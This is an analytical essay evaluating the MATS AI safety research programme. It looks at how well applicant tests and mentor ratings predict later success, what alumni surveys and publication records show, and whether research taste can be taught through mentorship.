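Mentors' ratings agree only weakly with the grades that MATS reviewers give to the research plan each fellow writes during the programme. According to MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the grades correlated with mentors' ratings at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0, and their correlation with later publication was close to zero. Reviewers and mentors may value different things, or both measures may be noisy. Either way, a low correlation between applications and mentors' ratings doesn't prove that fellows' ability was unpredictable.

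Mentors also give these ratings early, after a few months. Ma and colleagues found that students of future prizewinners had weaker records than other students for about ten years after graduation.

The same problems affect MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, which concludes that quality was stable and that the applicant pool probably limits it more than the selection method does. Each stream reviewed its own applicants in cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, and MATS added some central review in 9.0. The average ratings were 7.20 in cohort 6.0, 7.34 in 7.0, 7.16 in 8.0 and 7.52 in 9.0.

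The cohort with central review had the highest average rating, though the averages are close. In that cohort, 40% of fellows were rated 8 or above, compared with 22–33% in earlier cohorts. Given the spread of the ratings, chance alone would rarely produce a rise as large as the one from 8.0 to 9.0. But the rise could have come from different mentors or a stronger applicant pool. If mentors judge fellows against others they have known, their standards will rise as fellows improve, so average ratings could stay level even if selection got much better.

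### Testing research taste directly

Research taste may matter more than coding scores and publication counts to a funder looking for rare talent. MATS tried to test applicants' taste in cohort 10.0 by asking them to assess an imaginary research direction involving nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives results for 393 people at the last stage.

| Grade on the test | People | Ranked by a mentor |
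|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for cheating with AI | 24 | 12% |

The test predicted who was ranked with an AUC of 0.63, about the same as the composite's 0.62 for these people. The two scores were barely correlated (0.03), so the test seems to pick up something the composite misses. But when MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* added the more useful half of the test to the composite, the AUC rose by only 0.05, with a 95% range from just below zero to 0.10.

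We can't yet tell from these figures whether the test measures research taste. Mentors chose whether to use the test and presumably saw the grades, so part of its apparent accuracy may come from mentors relying on it. Cohort 10.0 had only just started when MATS did the analysis, so there were no performance ratings to compare with the grades. Cheating is a more immediate problem. The applicants flagged for it had an average mark of 64.2, almost identical to the top group's 64.4, so an applicant who used AI without getting caught would have looked like one of the best.

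A similar attempt for the policy track was less successful. In MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, the 16 people whom mentors ranked and the 66 they did not rank both averaged 3.2 on a writing test.

Neel Nanda, who supervises interpretability research, tests applicants by having them do research. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open (due Aug 29)*, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice. The best 32 or so would enter a five-week paid trial ending in a two-week project in pairs, and about eight would go on to the main programme.

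A five-week trial can reveal things that a résumé doesn't, such as what someone does when an experiment fails. According to MATS, mentors in cohort 10.0 ranked 8 of 14 trainees from Nanda's process who had failed its central screening. Most of these rankings came through Nanda's process, so they show that he disagreed with the screening, not that he was right. The trial also teaches people, and the fastest learners may be the ones who advance. Nanda is therefore selecting partly for how well people respond to training, which may be what a mentor most needs to know.

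### Selecting doctors who will do research

Academic programmes have had decades to see how their admissions decisions turned out. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) examines American programmes that train people as both doctors and scientists. It uses data on 4,659 graduates of 80 programmes who had finished all their training. It also uses records on 593 graduates from two universities, which include admissions committees' scores and publications during the PhD.

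They tested whether college grades, medical school entrance scores, time between college and the programme, and personal characteristics such as age and sex could predict later outcomes. These included finishing within eight years, working somewhere that suited the training, and the share of working time spent on research. For the national data, they fitted models to 70% of the graduates and tested them on the other 30%, which avoids the main weakness of MATS's models. No measure, alone or in combination, usefully predicted any of these outcomes, even when they compared only the top and bottom fifths of graduates.

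Some average entrance scores differed slightly between graduates in suitable jobs and those in unsuitable ones, and with thousands of people the difference was statistically significant. But the two groups overlapped so much that a person's score was almost useless for predicting which group they would end up in.

Range restriction applies here too, and Brass and colleagues limit their conclusion to the range of scores found among graduates. About 1,800 people apply each year and 700 enrol. In 2022 the average college grade was 3.68 out of 4 for applicants and 3.82 for those who enrolled. People with far worse grades might have struggled, but they rarely get in. The job outcome was also broad, counting any post in academia, government research or the drug industry as a success. A test could identify outstanding scientists and still fail to predict who gets such a post.

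In Agarwal and Gaule's study, by contrast, Mathematical Olympiad scores predicted later research. The exam may have been a better predictor because its problems resemble mathematical research more than an entrance test resembles running a medical lab. Its hardest problems also separated people near the top, where college grades bunch together. This is a reason to prefer difficult samples of real work over general measures of achievement.

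### Applicants who just missed

A study of grant applicants shows what can happen to people who narrowly miss a selection cutoff. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, followed junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005 for grants averaging $1.3 million. They compared 561 people whose scores were just good enough with 623 who just missed. Before the decision, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics, including publications, citations and the standing of their institution.

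Over the next ten years, the near misses and narrow winners who stayed active in the NIH grant system published about the same number of papers per person. But the near misses' papers were cited more on average. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners, even though the near misses each received about $290,000 less NIH funding in that period. The citation gap lasted into the second five years.

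Dropouts are an obvious explanation, as they were for the students who trained in big research groups. A year after the decision, near misses were 11.2 percentage points less likely than narrow winners to still be active in the system.

Wang and colleagues tested this by removing narrow winners until the same fraction of each group remained, choosing those who had turned out to have the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall. If two people have no highly cited papers, removing the one with 30 papers raises the group's success rate more than removing the one with three. This method probably gave the narrow winners a bigger boost than real dropouts would have, because people who give up after a rejection don't know how their future papers would have done.

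Each paper by a near miss still had 17% higher odds of being a hit. Dropouts may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the setback itself made people better, perhaps by teaching them something or strengthening their resolve. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gap, because their estimates of the causal effect, which rely on the jump in funding at the threshold, were only just statistically significant.

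The reviewers' scores still had some value, since applicants who scored well above the line later did substantially better than the near misses. As with the eight invented applicants, a score can separate strong applicants from weak ones across a wide range and still be useless for choosing between similar ones.

It also doesn't mean that the NIH should have funded the near misses instead, since they might not have improved with the grant. Rejection also led some people to leave. Suppose 90% of the narrow winners and 79% of the near misses stayed active, and those who stayed each wrote ten papers. Then 100 narrow winners would produce about 120 hits and 100 near misses about 127, so the better work of the near misses who stayed would only slightly outweigh the loss of those who left.

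This complicates the proposal to compare MATS applicants just above and just below the admission line. The comparison will understate what fellows gain from the programme if a narrow rejection spurs people to improve, and overstate it if rejection drives good people out of the field.

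## What do the careers of MATS alumni show?

Most people who finish MATS seem to go on working in AI safety. Surveys since 2024 have consistently found this, but many alumni didn't reply, and the surveys have no comparison group. The surveys also record what alumni think they gained, and MATS's publication records allow a comparison between fellows who stayed for different lengths of time.

### Where alumni work

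In October 2024, MATS published a survey of alumni from its first four programmes. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. Only one person worked on making AI more capable. About 68% had published alignment research.

More than half of the alumni are missing from these figures. The true share working in alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the missing alumni do, to 90%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share is probably below 78%.

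MATS followed up with the 36 fellows from its April to July 2024 extension phase about five months after it ended, and 18 replied. Six were doing independent research, which can describe very different situations. Four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations, three had no job, one had co-founded a safety organisation, and one was building skills in industry. Eleven of the 18 worked full-time on AI safety, and four did some safety-related work.

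Almost all of the 16 fellows who answered a survey towards the end of the extension wanted to join an existing safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models) and then did so. It attributed the unemployment partly to a shortage of safety jobs. Employment figures therefore depend on the number of jobs as well as the fellows' ability, so a well-trained cohort could do badly in a year when few organisations were hiring.

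A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. MATS gives no response rate, but 96 of the respondents came from cohorts 5 to 8, and a separate MATS analysis tracks publications by 295 alumni of those cohorts. This suggests a response rate of about a third, or lower if the analysis misses some alumni.

The table gives results for the 106 respondents whom MATS could assign to cohort 4 or later. It combines fellows who left after the main programme with those who stayed for the extension. The last column comes from the tracker, so it includes alumni who did not answer the survey.

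| Cohort | Replies | At an AI safety organisation | At a frontier lab | Respondents who had published | All tracked alumni who had published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 90% | 80% | 70% | not tracked |
| 5 | 10 | 90% | 70% | 100% | 65% |
| 6 | 23 | 100% | 78% | 74% | 76% |
| 7 | 30 | 93% | 73% | 73% | 77% |
| 8 | 33 | 97% | 94% | 36% | 59% |

The two employment columns aren't a reliable guide to where alumni work. Cohort 8 was on the programme in the summer of 2025, so its members had barely finished, if at all. Yet the table lists 31 of the 33 as working at frontier labs, and nearly all of them as working at an AI safety organisation too. MATS's commentary gives the share at safety organisations as "50–80%+", which doesn't match the table. MATS doesn't define the columns, which may record something looser than a current job or contain a processing error.

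The publication figures are more useful because we can check them against the tracker. In cohorts 6 and 7 together, 74% of respondents reported a publication, and the tracker lists one for 76% of all alumni of those cohorts. The respondents therefore don't seem to have been unusually productive, although the tracker's figures are newer, so non-respondents had more time to publish. In cohort 5, all ten respondents had published but only 65% of tracked alumni had, which is the bias we would expect if successful people are more likely to reply.

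Newer cohorts have also had less time to publish, so their lower publication rates are not evidence that MATS is getting worse. When MATS did its analysis, cohort 6 had had about two years to publish and cohort 9 only about six months. By then, 12 of the 87 alumni from cohort 9 had published.

In January 2026, MATS told prospective applicants that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% had co-founded an AI safety start-up. It counted 446 fellows and more than 150 papers, which had over 7,400 citations in total. It did not explain how it had counted alumni or how many it had failed to trace. It later reported a figure of 75% for alumni who finished before 2026, but may have used a different definition.

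These percentages give every alumnus equal weight. Rocket and colleagues expected most of MATS's impact to come from its most promising fellows. If they are right, the share of alumni in safety work could fall while the value of that work rose.

### What alumni think helped them

The 2025 survey also recorded how alumni thought MATS had helped them.

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
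| Better research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections made at MATS | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

In this table, alumni named skill more often than anything else. The written commentary contradicts this, saying that connections and a stronger résumé "dominate the list" and that alumni named skill less often. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* repeats the commentary's claim.

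The commentary would be right if it were comparing skill with sponsorship as a whole, since résumés, connections and references received 75 of the 126 mentions and skill received 32. But the table had three entries for sponsorship and only one for skill. If MATS had counted coding, experimental design and research taste separately, skill might have received more mentions in total.

Alumni also notice some kinds of help more easily than others. A fellow knows that her mentor wrote her a reference and may know that it got her an interview. Better judgement comes gradually, and she would probably have gained some of it in any research job. So the near-tie between skill and a stronger résumé doesn't mean the two mattered equally.

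The 2024 survey covered a more concrete outcome, publications. 78% of alumni said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This combined figure is hard to interpret, because someone who thought there was a one-in-five chance that MATS made the difference could fairly answer "possibly". Another 10% thought MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

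Ryan Kidd, the co-founder and chief executive of MATS, argues that speeding up researchers' careers matters more than converting people who would never have entered the field. In his view, researchers take a long time to develop and often need an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors, who pass on tacit knowledge. He thinks that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a city with a research community and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

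If Kidd is right, the result of a follow-up depends heavily on its timing. Suppose MATS gets a fellow into a research job one year after she applies, and she would otherwise have found the same job after three years. Comparing fellows like her with similar people who did not attend would show a large benefit after two years and none after five. An evaluator would need to measure how long people took to reach their first paper or job, as well as whether they reached one.

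### Fellows who stayed for the extension

Fellows who stayed for the extension were more likely to publish afterwards than those who left after the main programme, in all four cohorts for which MATS has publication figures for both groups.

| Cohort | Published, of those who left after the main programme | Published, of those who stayed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 22 points |
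| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 32 points |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 10 points |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 15 points |

Chance is unlikely to produce a gap as large as the one in cohort 6, which has a 95% range of about 15 to 49 points, but each of the other three gaps is small enough that chance could explain it.

The extra months may well have helped. Fellows in the 2024 extension told MATS that after the ten-week main programme they had only just built momentum and were far from publishable results. Many thought the extension was often the only part of MATS in which fellows produced work outsiders could judge.

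But MATS also chose who could stay for the extension. It accepted 36 of the 50 applicants, and it considered their mentor's endorsement, a graded research plan and whether they had secured outside funding. All three criteria favour someone whose project is already going well.

In cohort 6, 57 of the 75 fellows published. We can work out how much selection or training would be needed to explain the gap. Suppose first that the extension had no effect and the same 57 would have published anyway. If MATS had chosen 33 fellows for the extension at random, about 25 of them would have been among those 57. The actual number was 31, so MATS would have needed to pick only six more than expected by chance. Mentors who had watched the fellows work for ten weeks could plausibly have done that.

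If MATS instead chose no better than chance, about 20 of the 33 fellows who stayed would have published even without the extension, the same rate as those who left. The extension would then have produced the other 11 authors. The publication figures fit both explanations, and any mixture of the two, equally well.

The extension's true effect could be larger than 11 if the strongest fellows often take jobs at AI companies straight after the main programme. They may do excellent safety research that the company keeps private, but the comparison counts them as fellows who left early and didn't publish.

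Comparing whole cohorts avoids the question of who chose to stay for the extension. The share of tracked fellows who stayed rose from 44% in cohort 6 to 63% in cohort 7. If staying itself raised a fellow's chance of publishing by 32 points, the whole cohort's publication rate should have risen by about 6 points. It rose from 76% to 77%, though cohort 7 had less time to publish. This is slightly discouraging for the extension, but with about 75 people in each cohort, chance could easily hide a 6-point rise.

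The extension can also help fellows publish more without making them better researchers. MATS intends it as a time for turning results into papers, and four more months can be enough to finish a half-finished project. The quality of a fellow's next project, done without the mentor, would be better evidence of learning.

### What fellows learned during the programme

MATS has some more direct evidence of learning, but most of it comes from fellows' self-ratings. In summer 2023, fellows rated their understanding of the major alignment organisations' research plans at the start and end of the programme. A score of 10 meant they could discuss any organisation's plans well enough to seem fluent to its own researchers. The average score rose by 1.75 points, which Rocket and colleagues describe as a slight increase.

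The following winter, MATS put more questions to its fellows both before and after. Their average ratings, again out of 10, rose by:

- 1.93 points for knowledge of the field;
- 1.53 points for technical skill;
- 1.35 points for research taste;
- 1.25 points for having a clear account of how their research would reduce the risks from AI.

Mentors rated the fellows too, but only once in each programme. In summer 2023 they gave average scores of 7.0 for technical skill, 6.7 for knowledge of the field and 7.1 for research taste. For technical skill, 5 meant average for a researcher in the same area. The scores suggest that mentors thought well of their fellows, but they don't show that the fellows improved, since the fellows might have earned the same scores on arrival.

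Mentors' forecasts for the winter 2023–24 fellows (cohort 5) were also rather optimistic. Mentors assessed 56 fellows and thought that 77% could publish a first-author paper at a top conference within a year if they wanted to, and that 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. About two years later, the tracker listed a publication of any kind for 65% of the cohort's alumni. The assessed fellows and the tracked alumni aren't exactly the same group, and some fellows may not have wanted to publish, but the gap is still a reason to be careful with mentors' opinions of people they chose and taught.

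Self-ratings can be wrong in either direction. Fellows who enjoyed the programme may overstate their progress, but fellows can also improve and still rate themselves lower because they have learned how much there is to know. Two fellows in summer 2023 rated their knowledge of the field a point lower at the end than at the start. Rocket and colleagues suggest that they may have become more aware of what they didn't know, or may have rated themselves inconsistently because they couldn't see their earlier answers. One fellow claimed to know 30 professionals well enough to ask for advice at the start of the programme, but only 20 at the end.

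The same thing may have happened when fellows listed the obstacles to a career in alignment research. More of them named their publication record and their software engineering experience at the end of summer 2023 than at the start. They may have learned what employers wanted, since they had probably not become worse engineers.

The change was much larger for grant applications. At the start of the summer, 70% of fellows lacked confidence in writing a grant proposal, and by the end 80% felt confident. MATS had held a workshop in which someone from a major funder of alignment research explained how the funder made decisions. In the next cohort, 42 fellows applied to the same fund for money to continue their work and 30 received it. These grants at least reflect the judgement of outsiders, though MATS can't tell how many fellows would have won one without its help. Like the CeMENT workshops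 for economists, MATS may have been particularly good at teaching people how their profession works.

Mentors seem to have provided much, but not all, of what fellows valued. In summer 2023, 61% of fellows thought that at least half of the value of MATS had come from their mentor. Fellows who would otherwise have spent the summer at an alignment organisation attributed more of the value to their mentor. Rocket and colleagues think this is because people who already had contacts in the field gained less from making new ones. The result comes from a single cohort of 60, but it suggests that sponsorship matters most to newcomers.

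Self-reports are good evidence about things fellows can count, such as papers written or collaborators met. They are weaker evidence about research ability, and weaker still about how someone's life would have gone without MATS. In the same cohort, 17 of the 60 fellows answered an optional question comparing the programme with what they would otherwise have done that summer. Nine thought they would have spent their time "somewhat less usefully" and eight "much less usefully".

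MATS already tests applicants, so a better study could give fellows a similar test when they finish. Graders would score both sets of answers without knowing which came from before the programme, and the difference in scores would measure the improvement. The study would also need to test comparable people who did not attend.

### Following the waiting list

The MATS waiting list is the best available comparison group. Each of the 63 applicants on it for summer 2026 had a ranking from at least one mentor, so they resemble the fellows much more than the average rejected applicant does.

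An evaluator could compare the last few people offered a place in each mentor's stream with the first few on its waiting list, looking up their papers and jobs two years later. Comparing people within the same stream would account for differences between mentors' standards. Public records would be a better source than a survey, because people who didn't get in have little reason to answer one from MATS.

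The two groups would still differ slightly, because the mentors preferred the people who received offers. Movement on the waiting list could provide a fairer comparison. Suppose two mentors each have one applicant waiting, and a fellow turns down the first mentor to take a job. The first mentor's waitlisted applicant now gets a place and the second's does not, for a reason that has nothing to do with either applicant. The evaluator should compare everyone who received a late offer, including those who declined it, with everyone who didn't, because the strongest applicants may already have found something else by the time an offer comes.

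The main difficulty is the small sample. If half of the 63 waitlisted applicants published within two years, a comparison with 63 similar people who received offers would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Even if 60% of those with offers published, the evaluator couldn't tell whether MATS had helped. Combining four cohorts of the same size would reduce the margin to about 9 points.

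No AI safety programme appears to have published such a study. The summer 2026 cohort finished the main programme only in August, so a fair comparison of publications is at least a year away.

### Drawing lots

A lottery like the one for the CeMENT workshops would remove the remaining difference between the two groups. Mentors could sort applicants into those they definitely want, would be happy to take, and would not accept. MATS would admit everyone in the first category and fill the remaining places by lottery from the second. If 80 people competed for 40 places in each cohort, five cohorts would provide 200 winners and 200 losers, and the margin of error for the difference in their publication rates would be about 10 percentage points.

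Kidd has discussed randomising admissions to MATS and made the best case he could for a trial. He has also pointed out that the risk would fall on "broader civilization" rather than on the participants. Presumably he means that a lottery could give places to weaker researchers, and the field would lose the work of stronger ones. That loss would be serious if MATS drew lots among all its applicants, but much smaller if it drew only among people whom the mentors were happy to take and could barely tell apart.

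Kidd thinks that an independent team should ideally evaluate programmes like MATS, but that it would need expertise in AI safety strategy. He cares most about lowering the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly in the near term, and papers and jobs may be misleading measures of it. A lottery could show that MATS produces more published researchers, but it would not show that their research makes AI safer.

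It also wouldn't separate teaching from sponsorship, because the winners would get both at once. To separate them, MATS could randomly choose half of the fellows who had already arrived to get a second weekly hour with their mentor. Everyone would have the same office, peers and programme on their résumé, so a later difference in the quality of work between the two groups would come mostly from the extra time with the mentor. Some sponsorship would remain, since a mentor who knows a fellow better can write her a stronger reference. Grading the fellows' work blind would keep those references from influencing the result.

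MATS could also draw lots for the last few places in the extension. The winners and losers would have had the same main programme and equally strong endorsements, but only the winners would get the extra months. Comparing the two groups' next projects, not just the papers they finished during the extension, would show whether the extra time had made the winners better researchers.

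## Can judgement about which problems to work on be taught?

MATS fellows rated their gains in research taste almost as highly as their gains in technical skill. But a fellow can practise coding every day, while it may take two years to find out whether a problem was worth two years' work. Taste also covers smaller decisions, such as whether an odd result deserves another experiment, and people can learn to make those faster. How much taste someone needs depends on the job, and MATS divides researchers into three rough types:

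- **Connectors** develop new ideas about the problem and work out how to test them.
- **Iterators** run many experiments quickly, usually within a line of research that someone else began.
- **Amplifiers** manage people and projects, and explain the research to others.

MATS drew up these types after 31 interviews in early 2024. At the time, most employers wanted iterators. Small organisations rarely wanted another connector, because the founder already had an idea and needed people to test it. MATS thought it could develop iterators fairly quickly by giving technically able people a problem and a supportive community, but that connectors needed years of argument with people who knew the field. Because its main programme lasted only ten weeks, MATS relied heavily on selection and preferred applicants who were already about 90% of the way there.

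By late 2025 employers were more worried about taste. MATS Research, which runs MATS, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that taste was perhaps the most essential skill to develop and the hardest to define. Employers still wanted iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. These are impressions from interviews, and MATS Research had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings had held up.

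### Learning to execute

Ethan Perez, whom MATS considers an exemplary iterator, thinks most people can learn to execute well. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024), he gives rough weights to the qualities of his strong collaborators. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, and more than half of that is speed of implementation. Setting the direction of a project counts for 20%, split equally between daily decisions and the choice of what to study. Communication and teamwork make up most of the rest.

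Perez thinks most people could reach a good standard on these criteria after 6 to 18 months of deliberate practice, and doesn't think many of the criteria depend mainly on talent. He says he was still bad at implementing ideas quickly six months into his own research career. He also recommends experiments that take no more than about 16 hours, which give a researcher a lot of practice because they can run one overnight, read the result in the morning and start a better one that evening.

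Perez's estimate comes from experience, mostly with people who were good enough to work with him. His weights also apply specifically to highly experimental research on language models. He often sets the direction for newer collaborators himself, so taste may get little weight partly because the supervisor provides it.

### How a mentor could pass on taste

Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, compares learning taste to training a neural network, which needs many examples. Novices have few examples to learn from. An experiment can give an answer within hours or days, but a researcher may need months to learn whether a project was a good idea.

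An invented example shows how little a researcher can learn from a few projects. Suppose projects that start from a surprising result succeed 60% of the time, and projects that start from a theory succeed 40% of the time. A researcher who finishes a project every six months can try three of each kind in three years. There is only a 54% chance that the better kind will have more successes, with a 28% chance of a tie and an 18% chance that the worse kind will have more. If she could see the results of 60 projects of each kind, she would identify the better kind about 98% of the time.

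A student can get examples much faster from a mentor than from finished projects. Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research, describes an exercise for this in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. The student lists problems that might be important, and the mentor rates each from 1 to 10. The student can then discuss any rating she disagrees with, or run the experiment to see who was right. A MATS fellow who listed ten problems a week would get 120 ratings in 12 weeks.

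Nanda's method aims to get more out of each piece of advice:

1. Before asking the mentor which of two experiments to run, the student predicts the answer and the reasons for it.
2. If the answer is a surprise, she looks for the fact, rule of thumb or way of reasoning that she lacked.
3. She explains the mentor's reasoning in her own words and asks what she has missed.
4. When the result arrives, she compares it with what she expected and works out why any prediction failed.

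Making the prediction first matters because advice can seem obvious once we have heard it. The method would also help a student pick up the kind of tacit knowledge that Ma and colleagues think future prizewinners passed on. A course can't easily replace the method. One eight-week course from MAIA, an alignment group at MIT, aims to teach students to explain how they would judge whether a problem is tractable, neglected or important, but a student could learn to do that and still choose badly.

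Nanda thinks that talent matters but that taste is "largely learned". He argues this from experience and offers no test of it. His fellows are also unusual, since his selection trial favours fast learners.

The method also has a limit. Suppose a mentor can pick the better of two projects 70% of the time. A student who learns to predict the mentor perfectly will also be right 70% of the time, however many ratings she has seen. She can find out where the mentor is wrong only through the fourth step, comparing predictions with results, which is very slow when the choice is between whole projects.

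### Whose taste should a student learn?

If good researchers mostly agreed about which projects were promising, it wouldn't matter much which of them a student copied. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much they agree. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged 135 research proposals that an AI model had written in response to 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed it in pairs and then scored it again.

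The table shows how often researchers in one pair agreed with a researcher in the other pair about which of two proposals answering the same question was better. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Judgements included | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those made with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Only the 68% figure is clearly better than guessing. Baig and colleagues credit the combination of discussion and confidence, but discussion did not raise agreement overall. Even the rise from 59% to 68% could be due to chance, since each figure comes from about 70 comparisons.

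In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21%, people put different weights on importance, tractability and novelty. A mentor can quickly correct a misreading, but can't resolve a disagreement about how future systems will behave, because nobody knows yet.

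Researchers probably agree more about research in general than these figures suggest. The proposals came from one model and had passed several rounds of filtering, so the weakest ideas were already gone. When a researcher confidently scored proposals on different questions at least two points apart, the others agreed 79% of the time. A mentor may therefore be able to teach a student to avoid clearly weak projects, even if two mentors would give opposite advice about two decent ones. Agreement doesn't prove good taste, because the proposals weren't carried out to see which would succeed. MATS's test of applicants' taste has the same limitation.

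The disagreement is greater in conceptual research, which tries to work out what would make much more capable AI systems safe. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, John Wentworth (2022) argued that newcomers need about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful. He guessed that about 75% of those who came from machine learning first suggested some version of training an AI to help align AI. His own first idea was also one that newcomers often reinvent.

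Wentworth thought that people could get past these ideas much faster by looking for flaws in their own plans. He tried this with about a dozen people in the summer 2022 MATS programme. They proposed plans, argued about them in teams and often changed projects. They also spent two days learning to predict what Wentworth would say about an idea and a third day doing the same for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders.

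Wentworth's impression, which he called tentative and subjective, was that the programme had saved the typical participant about three years. He judged this by whether participants' project ideas resembled those of people three years further on, and there was no comparison group. He had also just spent two days teaching them to predict his opinions, so they might have seemed more mature to him without having become better at choosing problems. He suggested that other programmes could measure progress by how often people changed projects, although that would also count abandoning a good idea as progress.

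Evan Hubinger, another MATS mentor, replied that the supposedly bad ideas were reasonable directions for research. He thought the problem was that each was an entire research topic and not yet a plan for solving alignment. If Hubinger is right, a newcomer can keep one of these ideas but needs a mentor who can help her find a question within it that is small enough to answer.

Other replies were about the risk of teaching students to reject ideas. The statistician Radford Neal pointed out that a standard objection might be wrong, and that a newcomer would find it harder to question in conversation with a mentor than in a paper. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thought that too many people had already learned to imitate Yudkowsky, and that this had probably harmed the field. Quintin Pope argued that people reason badly without experiments and that the field dismissed ideas too quickly,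 often for the wrong reasons.

Wentworth answered that he gave his students very little feedback on particular ideas because he didn't want them to defer to him. He had asked them to predict his opinions so that they could keep those opinions separate from their own. Later, when he disagreed with one student, the student would say they had predicted it. He replied to Pope that nobody can prove an approach hopeless in such a young field, so most people should drop ideas that look unlikely to work and leave them to one or two others.

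In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, the theorist tsvibt worries even more about deference. He tells newcomers to invent complete plans for safe AI and work out why each must fail, and to do this five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. He wants mentors to keep their advice abstract, like a climbing coach who suggests trying more varied moves instead of saying where to put a foot. He acknowledges that he gives no evidence for this advice and doesn't know whether his own mentoring worked.

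Nanda and Wentworth recommend almost the same exercise, predicting what an experienced researcher will say. This is safer in experimental work, where results can soon show that the mentor was wrong. In conceptual work, a mentor's mistaken objection can survive for years, and it looks more like a consensus as more students learn it.

### Recruiting people who can already see a way in

By 2024 Wentworth had become more pessimistic about training. He argued that most alignment researchers worked on problems where they could make progress, like a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He thought most of these problems would not decide whether advanced AI was safe.

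Wentworth blamed selection more than bad teaching. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard problems and tractable ones, and 5 of those working on hard problems get results, compared with 40 of those working on tractable ones. If funders support only people with results, 40 of the 45 who remain will be working on tractable problems, though nobody has changed their mind about what matters. He accepted that the tractable problems could also be the right ones, but under this model that would be a coincidence.

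This kind of selection could also affect what mentors teach, because future mentors will come mainly from those 45 people. If students learn taste by imitation, most will learn it from someone who succeeded on a tractable problem. Mentorship would then make students better at choosing projects that produce papers, and an evaluator who counted papers would consider it a success.

Wentworth also thought that newcomers flinched from hard problems because they couldn't see where to start, whereas he had found that physicists often could. He therefore wanted the field to recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, and to let them form a community largely separate from the existing one. He blamed effective altruism student clubs for sending the field mostly ordinary science undergraduates. He had tried to train people instead, and concluded that nothing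 could replace years of technical study.

This apparent argument for selection depends heavily on training. Wentworth later explained that he valued physicists more for the range of applied mathematics they knew than for their raw intelligence. He thought people could in principle learn most of this mathematics through self-study, but that those who tried often failed for lack of motivation. A field that recruits physics postdocs is therefore selecting people whom physics departments have already trained for about ten years.

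His evidence was mainly his own experience, and he didn't count the physicists who had tried alignment without success. His account of recruitment also didn't match MATS well. Only about 20% of fellows in roughly the previous four programmes had been undergraduates, and about half of those MATS accepted were working professionals. Nanda's experience also conflicts with his, since Nanda finds that research taste from other fields often transfers badly and can bring unhelpful habits.

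Several critics doubted that anyone could yet identify the hard problems reliably. Theorists' lists of them differ, so a researcher who refuses to be distracted may spend years on the wrong one. One critic compared alignment with the early history of large language models, when many academics ignored the first papers on making models larger and nobody could tell whether the work was a step towards general AI or a dead end. Interpretability might be in the same position now. Wentworth partly agreed, saying that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expected.

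Another critic thought the work required unusual creativity and a willingness to stay confused for years, citing Darwin and Einstein. But we remember them because their patience succeeded, so a funder can't use their cases to estimate how often such patience succeeds.

When a physics doctoral student asked whether to apply to MATS, one researcher warned that the programme would push him towards tractable work, because fellows have to apply for an extension and funding soon after they arrive. A supporter of MATS replied that experienced mentors and critical peers were very valuable to a new researcher, but agreed that some fellows should have a year or two of funding without such deadlines. If deadlines are the problem, some people with good judgement may be choosing tractable projects because they need the next grant, and better teaching wouldn't change that.

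### What AI agents make scarce

AI agents can now do some of the work that the field has relied on iterators for. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026), agents based on the company's Claude model looked for further training that would correct 10 kinds of bad behaviour in AI models. They found fixes for all 10 without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on safety tests the agents had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had practised on.

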